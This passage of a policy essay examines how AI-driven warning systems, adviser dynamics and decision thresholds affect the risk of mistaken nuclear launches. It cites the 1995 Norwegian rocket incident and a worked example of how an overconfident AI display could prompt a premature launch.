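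Tao also gives long experience with a reliable system as a reason to expect more bias. This applies more to crews and advisers than to leaders, who may never have received a real attack warning. A leader's trust in the system would come second-hand, from an adviser who says it has never been wrong, and the leader would not remember the times it nearly was. Training with simulated failures could give leaders some experience of failure, but only if they attend the exercises themselves.

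Advisers could reduce or increase the risk. An adviser who has spoken to the radar site can correct a mistake the AI made from satellite data, but one who has seen only the AI's output makes its conclusion sound more certain without adding evidence. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop noticed that people who spoke confidently tended to gain authority, and that people found it hard to reopen a question once a group had begun to agree. Some also said that staff may tell leaders what they think leaders want to hear.

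Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser who co-wrote *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, told NTI that procedures should require the president to consult widely before using nuclear weapons when time allows. This could help with a slow decision to strike first, as in Tao's scenarios, if the people consulted have sources other than the AI, but it would do little for a president who has seven minutes to decide.

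The best-known case of a warning reaching a head of state came in January 1995, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) examines this incident among others. By most accounts, officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin through his nuclear briefcase, and the alarm ended within minutes when the rocket's path proved harmless. The radar had correctly detected a real rocket, so the incident tested how people interpreted a launch, not whether they trusted a false detection. It does show how much a leader can gain by waiting a few minutes.

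An unnecessary launch and a delayed one could both be catastrophic, so high stakes alone don't favour waiting. Workshop participants thought that leaders might act "just in case", partly for fear of being remembered as hesitant. The danger of waiting depends largely on what the country would lose. If its submarines could retaliate even after an attack had destroyed its land-based missiles, a leader might consider an unnecessary launch 100 times as bad as a delayed one. The leader would then need to be about 99% sure that the attack was real before launching. In the earlier example of a crisis, an alert from one sensor was 91% likely to be true, so this leader should wait for a second sensor. An overconfident AI could lead them to launch too early by displaying 99.9% based on the first sensor alone, and they couldn't tell from the briefing that the radars had yet to report.
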